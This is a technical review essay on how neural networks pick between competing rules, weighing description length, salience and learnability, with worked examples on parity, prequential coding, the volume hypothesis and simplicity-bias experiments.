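Suppose a network is learning to tell odd tiles from even ones. It loses 1 bit per label on the first 100 labels, 0.5 bits on the next 100 and 0.1 bits on the next 200, and then makes no more errors. The description length of what it has learned is

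100 × 1 + 100 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.1 = 170 bits

If the network learns half as fast, the first 200 labels take 1 bit each, the next 200 take 0.5 bits each and the last 400 take 0.1 bits each, so the description length is 340 bits. In general, a learning curve stretched over k times as many labels has k times the area.

This makes the measure useless for separating description length from learning speed, because the learning curve determines both. Different summaries of the curve can still disagree slightly. A network that loses 1 bit on each of the first 170 labels and nothing afterwards also scores 170 bits, but it gets below 0.2 bits per label after 170 labels, while the network in the example needs 200. Both summaries measure learning speed, however, so the difference between them doesn't give the experimenter an independent measure of simplicity.

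Marty and colleagues explicitly link simplicity to learnability, writing that "a simple model is one that can be learned quickly". To measure a feature's simplicity, they shuffle all the other features so that only that one predicts the label. The same procedure would measure learnability. Their framework predicts well which features a network relies on as the amount of data grows, including in an experiment with watermarks. This result supports a simplicity bias only if "simple" also means "quick to learn".

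Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, apply the same measure to ambiguous training sets. In one task, they train a network on a single example that maps a string of 40 a's to a string of 40 b's. The network could learn to output as many b's as there are a's, or to always output 40 b's. They then transmit two sets of answers for new strings, one following the counting rule and one following the memorising rule, and compare how many bits each set takes.

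For an LSTM without an attention mechanism (a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time), the counting answers took 0.01 nats to encode and the memorising answers took 97.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). All 100 seeds of this network learned to count. For a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, the counting answers took more than 590 nats and the memorising answers less than 1.4, and over 90% of the seeds memorised. The same rule can have a very short encoding for one learner and a very long one for another, so simplicity still depends on the description language, which is now the learner itself.

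Kharitonov and Chaabouni say that their measure also captures how fast the network learns. They add that in the limiting case where the sender transmits all the test answers in one block, the code length is just the trained network's loss on the conflict test. A shorter code then means only that the network already prefers that rule, and cannot explain why.

Measuring simplicity by network size may not separate it from learnability. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read each word's part of speech from a language model's internal representations. For comparison, they trained other probes to predict tags assigned to words at random. They measured description length with a prequential code and with a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and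 removes units that it doesn't need. Both codes gave the same ordering of the six description lengths, which covered three layers of the model and both kinds of tag. Voita and Titov conclude that needing little data and needing only a small network reflect the same property, the strength of the regularity in the data. Their evidence comes from one language model and one kind of task, so the two measures might still disagree elsewhere.

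### What excess description length changes

In January 2026, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a version that compares the learning curve with the final network's loss on new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n × L_test(θ*)

The sum is the prequential code length of n training labels. Each ℓ is the loss on a label before the network trains on it, θ_{i−1} are the weights at that point, and L_test(θ*) is the average loss of the final weights on a separate test set. If the network in the earlier example ended with a test loss of 0.05 bits instead of zero, its excess description length over the 400 labels would be 170 − 400 × 0.05 = 150 bits.

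Subtracting loss on new data instead of training loss matters most when a network memorises. Suppose a coin flip sets each of 400 labels, so the labels take about 400 bits to send. A large network can memorise them all and reach zero training loss. Subtracting that loss would leave 400 bits, as if the network had learned a very long rule. Its loss on new coin flips is still at least 1 bit per label, and about 1 bit if the network is well calibrated. Subtracting that loss for all 400 labels leaves an excess description length of about zero. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss that any network of that type could reach, but researchers often don't know what that is.

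However, a score near zero can mean either that the network learned the rule almost at once or that it never learned it. If "odd" is so hard for a network that it keeps guessing, its losses stay at 1 bit throughout training and testing, so the difference is zero. Experimenters therefore also need to check the final accuracy.

The new measure, excess description length, does not remove the overlap with learning speed. If a network needs twice as many labels to pass through the same losses, its excess description length doubles. Donoway and colleagues show that the value also depends on the training algorithm, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons. They report that in related experiments, teaching a language model a skill beforehand cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, though the wording of the task's rule had presumably not become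 any shorter.

Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, and they say reinforcement learning needs further work. An agent in a room receives rewards instead of labels, but one could still train its network on labelled images to identify the target tile, and measure the learning curve for that task alone.

### Measuring salience in the image

The most direct measures of salience come from the pixels. Footprint is the number of pixels that change when the cue changes, and amplitude is how much each one changes. The sum of the squared changes combines the two.

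Suppose each tile has 10 by 10 pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. Turning an empty red tile blue changes every pixel's red value from 1 to 0 and its blue value from 0 to 1, a squared change of 2 per pixel and 200 for the tile. Adding a black dot of 2 by 2 pixels to a red tile changes four red values from 1 to 0, a squared change of 4. By this measure, the colour change is 50 times as strong as the added dot. With dots of 4 by 4 pixels, the ratio would be 12.5. The comparison uses a single dot because adding one dot switches the number between odd and even, while going from three dots to five changes more pixels but leaves the number odd.

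Hermann and colleagues use amplitude in much the same way in their synthetic data, setting the ratio of the two cues' amplification factors to 4 in one experiment and 32 in another.

Perception researchers measure how noticeable a stimulus is by finding its detection threshold. *Discrimination learning with variable stimulus 'salience'* describes how they vary a property of the stimulus from a level where nobody detects it to one where detection is reliable, and back again. An experimenter could do the same with images by lowering a cue's contrast until a fixed detector can no longer find it. The article also notes that salience can change during learning, so the measurement should come before training.

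Pixel counts give a cue the same salience for every architecture, even though architectures respond differently to the same cue. For example, a fine checkerboard and a solid block can differ from the background by the same total amount, but a network that averages over neighbouring pixels will barely respond to the checkerboard. To account for this, an experimenter can pass the images through an untrained network with random weights and fit a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's outputs, to detect the cue. The more easily the readout detects the cue, the more salient the cue is for that architecture.

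The readout in this method should detect whether a dot is present. If it has to report whether the number of dots is odd, the score also reflects the difficulty of the rule. Accuracy can also be too insensitive a measure. Voita and Titov point out that accuracy does not clearly favour trained representations over random ones, and on the lowest layer of their language model, the probe did better on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Earlier researchers had brought out differences by giving the probe less training data, but then the score would also depend on learning speed. It would be safer to keep the data fixed, add noise to the images, and record how much noise it takes to lower the readout's accuracy to a set level.

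### When salience is a learning rate

Kernel eigenvalues are a more theoretical measure of salience. For very wide networks, theorists can approximate training with a kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* studies shortcuts with this kind of kernel. The kernel breaks the labels down into patterns, each with its own eigenvalue κ. With a squared-error loss and a small step size η, the remaining error on a pattern after t steps is proportional to e^(−ηκt), so a pattern with an eigenvalue of 4 takes a quarter as long to learn as one with an eigenvalue of 1. Because the eigenvalues predict learning speed, they can't serve as a measure of salience that is independent of it.

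Psychologists who study conditioning build the same link into their definition of salience. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule for how an animal comes to expect an outcome, such as food, after a cue, such as a light:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and the outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes in one trial. As *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* explains, λ is usually 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The prediction error is λ − ΣV. α is the cue's salience, and β is a similar factor for the outcome.

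A cue with a higher α gains strength faster when trained alone. *Behavior Stability and Individual Differences in Pavlovian Extended Conditioning* gives the strength of a single cue that starts at zero as V(t) = λ(1 − e^(−αβt)). With β = 1 and λ = 1, a cue with an α of 0.2 reaches 90% of its final strength after 11 trials, and one with an α of 0.1 after 22. Both eventually reach a strength of 1.

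If the two cues always appear together, they share a single prediction error. In the first trial they gain 0.2 and 0.1, which leaves an error of 0.7. In the second they gain 0.14 and 0.07, which leaves 0.49. The stronger cue gains twice as much in every trial, so when the two strengths add up to 1 and learning stops, it has two thirds of the total and the weaker cue has one third. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* says this can explain overshadowing, in which a salient cue reduces what an animal learns about a weaker cue beside it.

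*Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* describes α as "a learning rate for cues" and fits the model's parameters to each participant's responses. Later models still link salience to learning rate. The three models in *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* define salience differently, but in each one salience multiplies the change in associative strength.

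So an experimenter can't use α to measure salience separately, but the rule does give a precise form to one possible explanation, that salience matters only because it acts as a learning rate. To test that explanation, the experimenter has to measure the cue's size from the image.

### Timing each rule alone

To measure solo learning time, an experimenter chooses a criterion, such as 95% accuracy on new rooms, and counts the steps or examples that new networks need to reach it. The network design, training algorithm and settings must match those of the main experiment. Several seeds are necessary because results vary from run to run. Marty and colleagues, for example, averaged ten runs for each small dataset and three for each larger one.

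The choice of accuracy criterion can determine which rule appears easier to learn. Suppose a network learning "red" reaches 90% accuracy after 2,000 steps but needs 20,000 to reach 99%, while a network learning "odd" stays at chance for 8,000 steps and then jumps to 99% by step 9,000. "Red" is learned faster if the criterion is 90%, but "odd" is learned faster if it is 99%. An experimenter who wants to match two rules on learnability should therefore compare the whole learning curves. Leaving out runs that never reach the criterion would make a hard rule look easier than it is.

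Steps and examples are also different units. A network can train on the same few examples many times, so a rule might need few examples but many steps. The prequential measures count examples. For an agent that gathers its own data, a natural unit is the number of moves it makes in the rooms.

Learnability is also harder to measure in agents, because they have to learn to walk as well as to recognise the goal. If walking takes a million moves to learn, recognising red another 10,000 and recognising odd another 100,000, the red rule takes 1.01 million moves in total and the odd rule 1.1 million. The two rules look almost equally learnable, although odd takes ten times as long to recognise as red. Starting both agents as copies of one that can already walk to a marked tile would remove most of this shared time.

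### Which measures can be used together

The table lists what goes into each measure and where it overlaps with the other properties.

| Measure | What it depends on | Overlap | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal count | The rule and a chosen language | None by definition | Description length |
| Share of input flips that change the answer | The rule and the encoding of its inputs | None by definition | A second check on description length |
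| Smallest network that fits | The rule, the images and the permitted connections | Salience, and learnability if researchers find the network by training | A rough check only |
| Frequency under random weights, local volume | The rule, the images and the network | Salience | A rough check only |
| Prequential code length, excess description length | The learning curve | Learnability | Learnability |
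| Footprint and amplitude | The image | None by definition | Salience |
| Linear readout from an untrained network | The image and the network | Description length, if it reads out the rule's answer; learnability, if training data are scarce | A second check on salience |
| Kernel eigenvalue | The images, the labels and the network | Learnability | Predicting learnability |
| Rescorla–Wagner α | The learning curve | Learnability | Learnability |
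| Solo steps or examples to a criterion | The rule, the images and the learner | Changes in either of the other properties can affect it | Learnability |

The three properties stay distinct if the experimenter measures simplicity with a literal count, salience with a pixel measure and learnability with solo learning time. The first two don't involve a network, so the experimenter can fix them before any training. But changing either one can also change the solo learning time, so the experimenter has to time every new version of a rule again and adjust something else until the times match.

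## Can a simple rule be hard to learn, and a complex one easy?

Gradient descent can be slow to learn a rule that takes few bits to state and quick to learn a much longer one. Researchers disagree about what "simple" means, and whether simplicity and learnability are different properties depends on the definition.

### A short rule and a long one

Suppose each input consists of 51 switches, each set at random to +1 or −1. All the switches have the same amplitude, so none is more salient than the others. The label is also +1 or −1 and follows one of two kinds of rule.

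Under a parity rule, the label is the product of three particular switches. There are 51 × 50 × 49 / 6 = 20,825 ways to choose the three, so naming the rule takes log₂ 20,825, or about 14.3 bits. Under a voting rule, each switch has a fixed sign. Multiplying each switch by its sign gives 51 votes, and the label is the majority. Each sign takes one bit, so naming the rule takes 51 bits.

These figures leave out the length of the definitions of parity and vote, but which rule is simpler does not depend much on the language used to describe them. With only "and", "or" and "not", a formula for the parity of three inputs needs 10 literals, while a formula for the vote needs at least 51, one for each switch.

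The shorter rule also needs fewer examples in principle. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong triples, so 25 examples leave only the right one more than 99.9% of the time. No learner can reliably identify the vote from fewer than 51 examples, because each label carries at most one bit. A computer could check all 20,825 triples almost instantly. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, also learns parities quickly if the labels contain no errors. Parity is hard only for some kinds of learner, including gradient descent.

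### Why gradient descent finds the longer rule first

Gradient descent adjusts each weight by an average over examples. For a unit that takes a weighted sum of the switches, with all weights starting at zero, the first adjustment to each weight is proportional to the average product of its switch and the label, which is their correlation.

In the vote, a switch decides the label only when the other 50 votes are tied, which has a probability of about 0.112, so its correlation with the label is about 0.112 times its sign. A single step along these correlations gives all the weights the right sign and the same size, and the unit then computes the vote exactly. When the correlations are estimated from about 1,000 examples, all 51 signs are right about 99% of the time.

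In the parity rule, every one of these correlations is zero. For either value of one relevant switch, the product of the other two is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Even knowing two of the three relevant switches doesn't help predict the label. The average adjustment to each of the 51 weights is zero, so the unit learns nothing.

A more general argument applies to other networks. A statistical-query learner receives only averages over the data, each with some error, and gradient descent is roughly a learner of this kind. Barak and colleagues explain that any two different parities are uncorrelated, so testing a wrong triple gives no hint about which of its switches are right. It also follows that, for any quantity between −1 and 1 that the learner averages, the squares of that quantity's correlations with the 20,825 parities add up to at most 1. A typical correlation is then no more than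 √(1/20,825), or about 0.007, and distinguishing that from zero takes on the order of 20,000 examples. For a parity of k inputs among n, the number of noisy queries must grow at least as fast as nᵏ, while the number of examples needed in principle grows only as k log n.

Networks can still learn parity because nonlinear units receive a weak training signal from it. Consider a ReLU unit with equal weights that is active only when at least 29 of the 51 switches are at +1. When it is active, any two switches agree about 51.2% of the time. Multiplying a parity switch by the label gives the product of the other two parity switches, so its weight gets an average push of 0.0047. For any other switch, the push depends on a product of four switches and averages about 0.0002 in the opposite direction. The push on a parity switch is about 24 times weaker than the vote's 0.112, and detecting it takes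 roughly 100 times as many examples.

Barak and colleagues call this difference between relevant and irrelevant inputs a Fourier gap. They use it to prove that two-layer ReLU networks can learn parities of an even number of inputs. In experiments with 10, 20 or 30 inputs and parities of two, three or four of them, all 15 of their main network configurations learned the rule within 100,000 steps. They counted a configuration as successful if at least 5 of 25 runs succeeded at one or more of the learning rates they tried. Most learning curves stayed near chance for a long time, then improved suddenly. They did not train the same networks on votes, so the claim that the vote is learned sooner rests on the gradient calculation.

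The parity also reads only 3 switches, while the vote reads all 51. A network whose initial weights are spread over all the switches might favour rules that use all of them. Using a vote among three unknown switches with unknown signs instead removes this difference. There are 20,825 × 8 = 166,600 such rules, so specifying one takes 17.3 bits, three more than specifying the parity. Each of its switches has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, so gradient descent should learn it sooner than the larger vote. But the three-switch vote is longer than the parity only in some languages, because a majority of three is shorter to write than a parity in a language without "xor".

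### Short rules that random weights rarely produce

The counting argument for simplicity gives only an upper limit on how often random weights compute a function, so it implies that complex functions are rare but not that simple ones are common. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) explains why there is no matching lower limit. A universal computer fed random bits produces a given output with probability at least 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the output's shortest program, because the bits may happen to form that program. A network of fixed design cannot run every program, so it may have very few weight settings that compute a function with a short description. For example, a single threshold unit has none that compute parity.

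They give a less extreme example for a single threshold unit with seven inputs. One function outputs 1 only for the inputs 1000000 and 0100000, and another only for 1000000 and 0111111. The two are about equally complex, but random weights produce the second far less often. The input 0111111 overlaps with many others, so weights that switch the unit on for it usually switch it on for them too.

A defender of the counting argument can reply that such cases matter little overall. Dingle and colleagues show that functions at least Δ bits below their limits have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1). For Δ = 10 that is 0.2%, so a random draw nearly always produces a function close to its limit.

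This reply is less useful for comparing two particular goals, because a designer does not choose them by drawing random weights. In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) tested how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable, using a simple finite-state machine, economic time series, RNA shapes and polynomial curves. The prediction was right 78% to 82% of the time when random inputs had produced the two outputs, and 63% to 80% of the time when each output found was equally likely to be picked. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An intended goal and its proxy are more like the second kind of pair.

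Parity is a clear example of a rule that is short to describe but rare among random networks. Barak and colleagues note that a random network's chance of correlating noticeably with a given sparse parity falls exponentially as the number of inputs grows, because the irrelevant inputs account for nearly all of the network's behaviour. The length of the rule's description grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

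Random weights also rarely produce the vote. If the initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative, all 2⁵¹ votes are equally common, so none can have a probability above 2^(−51). With its constants set to a = 1 and b = 0, the bound limits the probability of a 14.3-bit parity to about 100 billion times that value, but the actual probability may be far lower. We therefore can't tell from the two description lengths which rule random weights produce more often.

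### Is simplicity just ease of learning?

Suppose a designer keeps only the inputs on which a particular parity and a particular vote give the same label, about half of all inputs. Both rules fit this training set. If networks learn the rule with the fewest symbols, they should learn the parity. But each switch is still as correlated with the label as it would be under the vote alone, so gradient descent should move towards the vote.

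One response is that the vote was always the simpler rule. Marty and colleagues define a model's description length relative to the learner, because a learning algorithm may have built-in knowledge that lets it express some rules briefly. They estimate this length with prequential coding, so a network that guesses at parity for thousands of examples would produce a very long code. In their theory, a learner minimises the length of its model plus the number of bits needed to specify the labels that the model fails to predict. The parity and the vote both predict every label in the ambiguous set, so only model length matters, and more data of the same kind would not change the choice.

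If simplicity means ease of learning for a gradient-trained network, it makes no sense to separate it from learnability, and parity is no counterexample because it is not simple for such a network. This definition avoids an arbitrary choice of language for describing rules, but it makes "the simplest rule wins" mean little more than "the rule that is easiest to learn wins". That claim is still testable, because a rule's learning curve when trained alone might not predict which of two rules wins when both fit the data. An experimenter can also test whether the number of literals in a rule predicts anything further once the learning curves match, although people who define simplicity this way would not call that a test of simplicity.

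### Does training sample from the weights that fit?

A second group of researchers thinks that volume in weight space determines which function a network learns. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compare the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends at a given function with the probability of getting that function by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. They argue that the second probability largely determines the first, and that differences due to the training algorithm are second-order effects.

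In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with SGD a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, on 10,000 images. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ possibilities. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. A function's two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. However, the researchers estimated the random-sampling results with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, rather than by drawing random weights.

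Agreement within a factor of ten is impressive when probabilities range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it is less useful for predicting which of two goals training will produce. If random sampling produces both goals equally often, a tenfold error in their ratio would mean that training produces one of them about 91% of the time.

On this view, it is meaningful to separate volume from learnability. An experimenter could in principle find two rules with equal volumes and different learning speeds, and SGD should then learn them about equally often. Description length matters only as a guide to volume, and the parity example shows that it can be a very rough one.

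Later comparisons have given mixed results. *Neural Redshift* (2024) discusses an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which networks with random weights generalised well as long as they fit the training data closely. The result holds with a different loss function but disappears in an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions, which suggests that the architecture is responsible for the good generalisation. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network made no training errors and found that it generalised worse than one trained with SGD. They could use at most 32 training examples, because the search quickly becomes computationally impractical.

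Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested whether the amount of data explains the disagreement, using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. To estimate how many weight settings have each level of test accuracy, they ran a random walk that steers away from accuracy levels it has visited often. The table gives their results for the smallest network on handwritten digits.

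| Training images | Test accuracy, random sampling | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on both datasets, although in a few cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and found that typical weights that fit the data often generalised as well as trained weights, or better.

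*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) proved that random weights that fit the data can generalise even in deep networks with continuous weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, its bound on the error grows in proportion to wdWD/n, where W and D are the network's width and depth, w and d are those of a smaller network that computes the true rule, and n is the number of examples. For a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, and a rule that fits in width 10 and depth 2, wdWD is 200,000, while the full network has about 9 million weights. Random weights can generalise because a larger network can contain the smaller one in an enormous number of ways. The proof does not show that SGD picks the same functions as random sampling.

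None of these comparisons shows which of two goals a network learns, because they measure accuracy on new examples like the training examples, where an intended goal and a perfect proxy give the same answers. The narrowing gap in Pakman and colleagues' results may not carry over to the choice between goals, because adding ambiguous examples never rules out the proxy, whereas adding digit images rules out more wrong functions. Networks trained with SGD and networks found by random sampling could have the same test accuracy and still follow different goals in a conflict test.

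### Or do training dynamics decide?

The third position is that the path of training determines which rule a model learns. The model first learns the rule with the strongest early gradient signal. Through gradient starvation, this can leave little signal for learning another rule, no matter how much of weight space that other rule occupies.

Barak and colleagues give evidence that SGD learns parities gradually rather than by blind search. It was strengthening the right inputs all along, even while the accuracy still looked like guessing. A blind search is most likely to succeed at the very start, but a million runs produced no unusually early successes. Learning times depended mostly on the initial weights and much less on the random choice of examples. Very wide networks also gained little speed from extra width, although a blind search would get faster with more units searching at once.

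This is strong evidence about how SGD reaches a parity, but weaker evidence against the volume account, which concerns the function training ends with. Once enough examples have ruled out every other function, random weights that fit the data would also have to compute the parity, even if finding them took impossibly long.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) challenges the volume account more directly. It studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network that multiplies several matrices together. The proofs show that when the network is wide compared with its depth, typical weights that fit the data do not generalise well, so good generalisation requires gradient descent. Typical weights do generalise when the network is deep compared with its width. Whether gradient descent is needed may therefore depend on the architecture.

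Scherlis and Belrose call their volume estimates "broadly consistent" with the volume account, and they suggest a more direct test. An experimenter could measure the share of initial weights that leads to a given behaviour after training, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour, and then compare that share with the behaviour's volume.

If training dynamics determine which rule a network learns, simplicity and learnability are separate properties, and description length should have no effect of its own once two rules are equally easy to learn. Equal ease is hard to measure, however. Solo learning times come from networks that learn one rule at a time, while in an ambiguous training set, learning one rule reduces the error signal available for learning the other. One rule might therefore still have an advantage over another with the same solo learning time.

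## What happens when a cue's complexity is varied?

When a network can use either a simple cue or a complex one, it usually relies on the simple one, sometimes even when the complex cue is more reliable. Four supervised experiments found this with very different cues. None of them shows that description length is the cause, because in all four the simple cue was probably also faster to learn, and in some it was more salient.

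### One cut against many

Two groups published the first of these designs in 2020. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made each cue a single number between −1 and 1, and measured a cue's simplicity by how many cuts of the number line it takes to separate the two classes. (This Shah is not the one who worked on Monster Gridworld and Tree Gridworld.) The "linear" cue takes one cut, at zero, because one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1. In a "five-slab" cue, the classes alternate over five bands of the line, so separating them takes four cuts. A seven-slab cue takes six.

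The main dataset had 50,000 examples, each with one linear cue and 49 five-slab cues. Every cue predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a cue's values across the test examples, which broke its link with the label. They scored how well the network's outputs still ranked the two classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear cue lowered the score to about 0.5, while shuffling all 49 slab cues left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result. Networks trained without the linear cue reached 100% accuracy using the slab cues, so networks could learn those cues but did not use them when the linear cue was present.

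The networks still followed the linear cue in another dataset, where it predicted the label only 95% of the time and the seven-slab cues predicted it perfectly. They got about 95% of the test examples right and between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they had memorised most of the exceptions to the linear rule instead of learning a slab rule that had none. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings, and none fixed this.

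The main dataset only partly controlled for salience. All the cues had the same range and the same gap of 0.2 between neighbouring bands, but the published settings imply that the linear cue's average squared value was 0.37, against 0.20 for a five-slab cue. By that measure, the linear cue was almost twice as salient. A further dataset provides the best-matched comparison in any of the four experiments. It has one five-slab cue and 49 seven-slab cues, all with an average squared value of 0.20. Networks relied entirely on the five-slab cue, so they can prefer a cue that needs fewer cuts even when its signal is no larger.

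Learning speed probably differed even there. The linear cue averages 0.55 in one class and −0.55 in the other, which gives gradient descent a strong signal from the first step. A slab cue averages zero in both classes, so it gives a single linear unit no signal, as with parity. Five-slab and seven-slab cues also have the same average square in both classes. The classes first differ in their average fourth power, by 0.11 for five slabs and 0.03 for seven. This is only a rough guide to what a network can learn early, but it suggests that the five-slab cue is faster to learn. Shah and colleagues report that networks learn both kinds quickly, but this does not establish that they learn them at the same speed.

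One experiment by Shah and colleagues bears on whether a network keeps the rule it learns first. They trained a network on seven-slab cues alone, then substituted a linear cue for a slab cue the network did not use, and continued training. The network came to rely partly on the linear cue. When they instead started from weights halfway between the slab-trained network and a random one, the network switched to the linear cue completely. Learning the slab cues first therefore made the network more likely to keep using them, but less so than a strict "first rule wins" account would predict. Shah and colleagues suggest that the slab-trained network could still learn the new cue because its training loss was not yet zero.

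Researchers also stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or truck. Several image networks used only the digit, although GoogLeNet could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. With these images, nobody can count the cuts needed to separate the classes using each cue. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers used such composite images because they had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The digit may be the simpler cue, but it is also a bright figure on a plain black background, so it may be more salient too.

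### An exclusive-or among equal inputs

The second design from 2020 keeps the inputs the same size and changes the operation the network must perform on them. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave a five-layer network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. Sixteen carried an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other sixteen carried a hard cue, the exclusive-or of two inputs. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the easy cue's predictivity varied from 50% to 100%. They used 256 training examples and five runs per condition.

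When the easy cue was barely predictive, the network relied on the hard one. It switched to the easy cue before that cue became as predictive as the hard one. When the easy cue was 80% predictive, the network already relied more on it, although following the hard cue would have halved the network's errors.

Since every input is a 0 or a 1, neither cue has a larger amplitude, but the easy cue still has a head start. Hermann and Lampinen trained a linear readout on the final hidden layer of untrained networks, and it recovered the easy cue's answer about 75% of the time, while the hard cue's answer was at chance. During training the network also learned the easy cue first, but this early lead could be reversed. With the easy cue at 65%, the network's use of it rose quickly and then declined as it learned the hard cue, because training kept penalising the easy cue's errors. Training would not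 correct an agent with a perfect proxy in this way, because the proxy would make no errors to penalise.

The same paper has a visual experiment in which the readout measures something closer to salience. Each image shows an object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In untrained networks, colour was the easiest property to read out, followed by shape and then texture. When two properties predicted the label equally well, trained networks favoured the one that was easier to read out before training. Each task only requires the network to name a property's value, so the rules are about equally long. A difference in salience would explain this result at least as well as a difference in simplicity.

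*Complexity Matters* (2024) later varied the complexity of a misleading Boolean cue in steps. A two-layer network took longer to learn the intended rule when the misleading cue was simpler or correlated more strongly with the label. Even a misleading cue almost as complex as the intended rule caused some delay. The paper attributes part of this effect to differences in the strength of each cue's learning signal, so here too a simpler cue has a learning advantage.

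### Four cues in the same picture

Each image in Scimeca and colleagues' "diagonal" training set shows a small figure on a black background. The figure's colour, scale, shape and orientation each have three values, which change together, and each cue predicts the label perfectly. The team trained three networks ten times each: a fully connected network, a convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. All three followed colour almost exclusively. ResNet20 also picked up some of the other cues, scale most, then shape, then orientation. When colour was removed from the predictive cues, scale took its place.

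To explain this order, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training images. They also estimated how much of the weight space leads to each cue by taking a network that followed that cue, shifting its weights by a set distance, retraining it and checking whether it still followed the cue. The largest shift after which the network still follows the cue is the size of that cue's basin of attraction.

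| Cue | Parameters in the smallest network that fits | Rank in preference | Rank in basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The parameter counts match the order of preference exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The count for orientation may reflect failed training, since none of the networks the team tried could learn those labels. The basin sizes differ from the order of preference only in putting shape ahead of scale. Scimeca and colleagues correctly say that this order largely follows the preferences, but two random orderings of four cues agree that well one time in six. They explain the preferences by proposing that simple cues win because they occupy more of the weight space. However, scale has a smaller basin than shape, even though it needs fewer parameters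 and networks prefer it. This is a weak objection because a distance measured around individual networks is a crude guide to volume, but it leaves the claim that simpler cues occupy more of the weight space without clear support.

A larger problem is that the parameter counts include the parameters needed to perceive the cue. The four rules are almost the same length in words. Each assigns three values to three labels, and there are only six ways to do that, so once the property has a name, the rule takes about 2.6 bits. The more than 200-fold range in parameters must come mostly from finding the property among the pixels. A network can recognise colour by adding up the red, green and blue values over the whole image, wherever the figure is, but to recognise shape it has to detect an outline in many positions. If the experimenter always drew the figure in the centre, at one size and one angle,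 a few well-chosen pixels would distinguish a square from an ellipse, and a much smaller network would probably be enough for the same shape rule.

Supporters of the simplicity account can reasonably reply that a network computes a function from pixels to labels, so the function's description should include the work of finding the figure's outline. The counting argument is about such functions. But if simplicity is defined this way, making a cue more visible may also make it simpler, so the experiment cannot separate simplicity from salience.

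In a second set of experiments, on photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity over gender and gender over age. None of the three alone accounted for the networks' full accuracy, which suggests that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Experimenters are more likely to know every cue in images they draw themselves.

### More patterns in the same column

The most recent design comes closest to changing a rule's length while leaving the cue's appearance alone. Marty and colleagues show a network a 32-by-32-pixel image containing a handwritten digit, labelled by whether the digit is 5 or more. They can flip a share of the labels, which makes the digit a less reliable cue.

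Each image shows a red or green digit and belongs to one of two environments. Red goes with high digits in the first environment and low digits in the second. Colour alone gives the right answer 75% of the time if three quarters of the images come from one environment, but it is no better than guessing if the environments are equally common.

The rightmost column of pixels contains a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels that are either on or off. Each environment has its own bank of K random patterns, and K ranges from 1 to 100. The watermark identifies the environment, which is needed to interpret the colour, so it predicts the label only in combination with the colour. A network that has memorised all 2K patterns can use both cues to be right every time, even where the experimenters flipped the label, because the colour follows the flipped label. To do so, it must compute an exclusive-or of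 colour and environment, which is awkward to learn by gradient descent even when K is 1.

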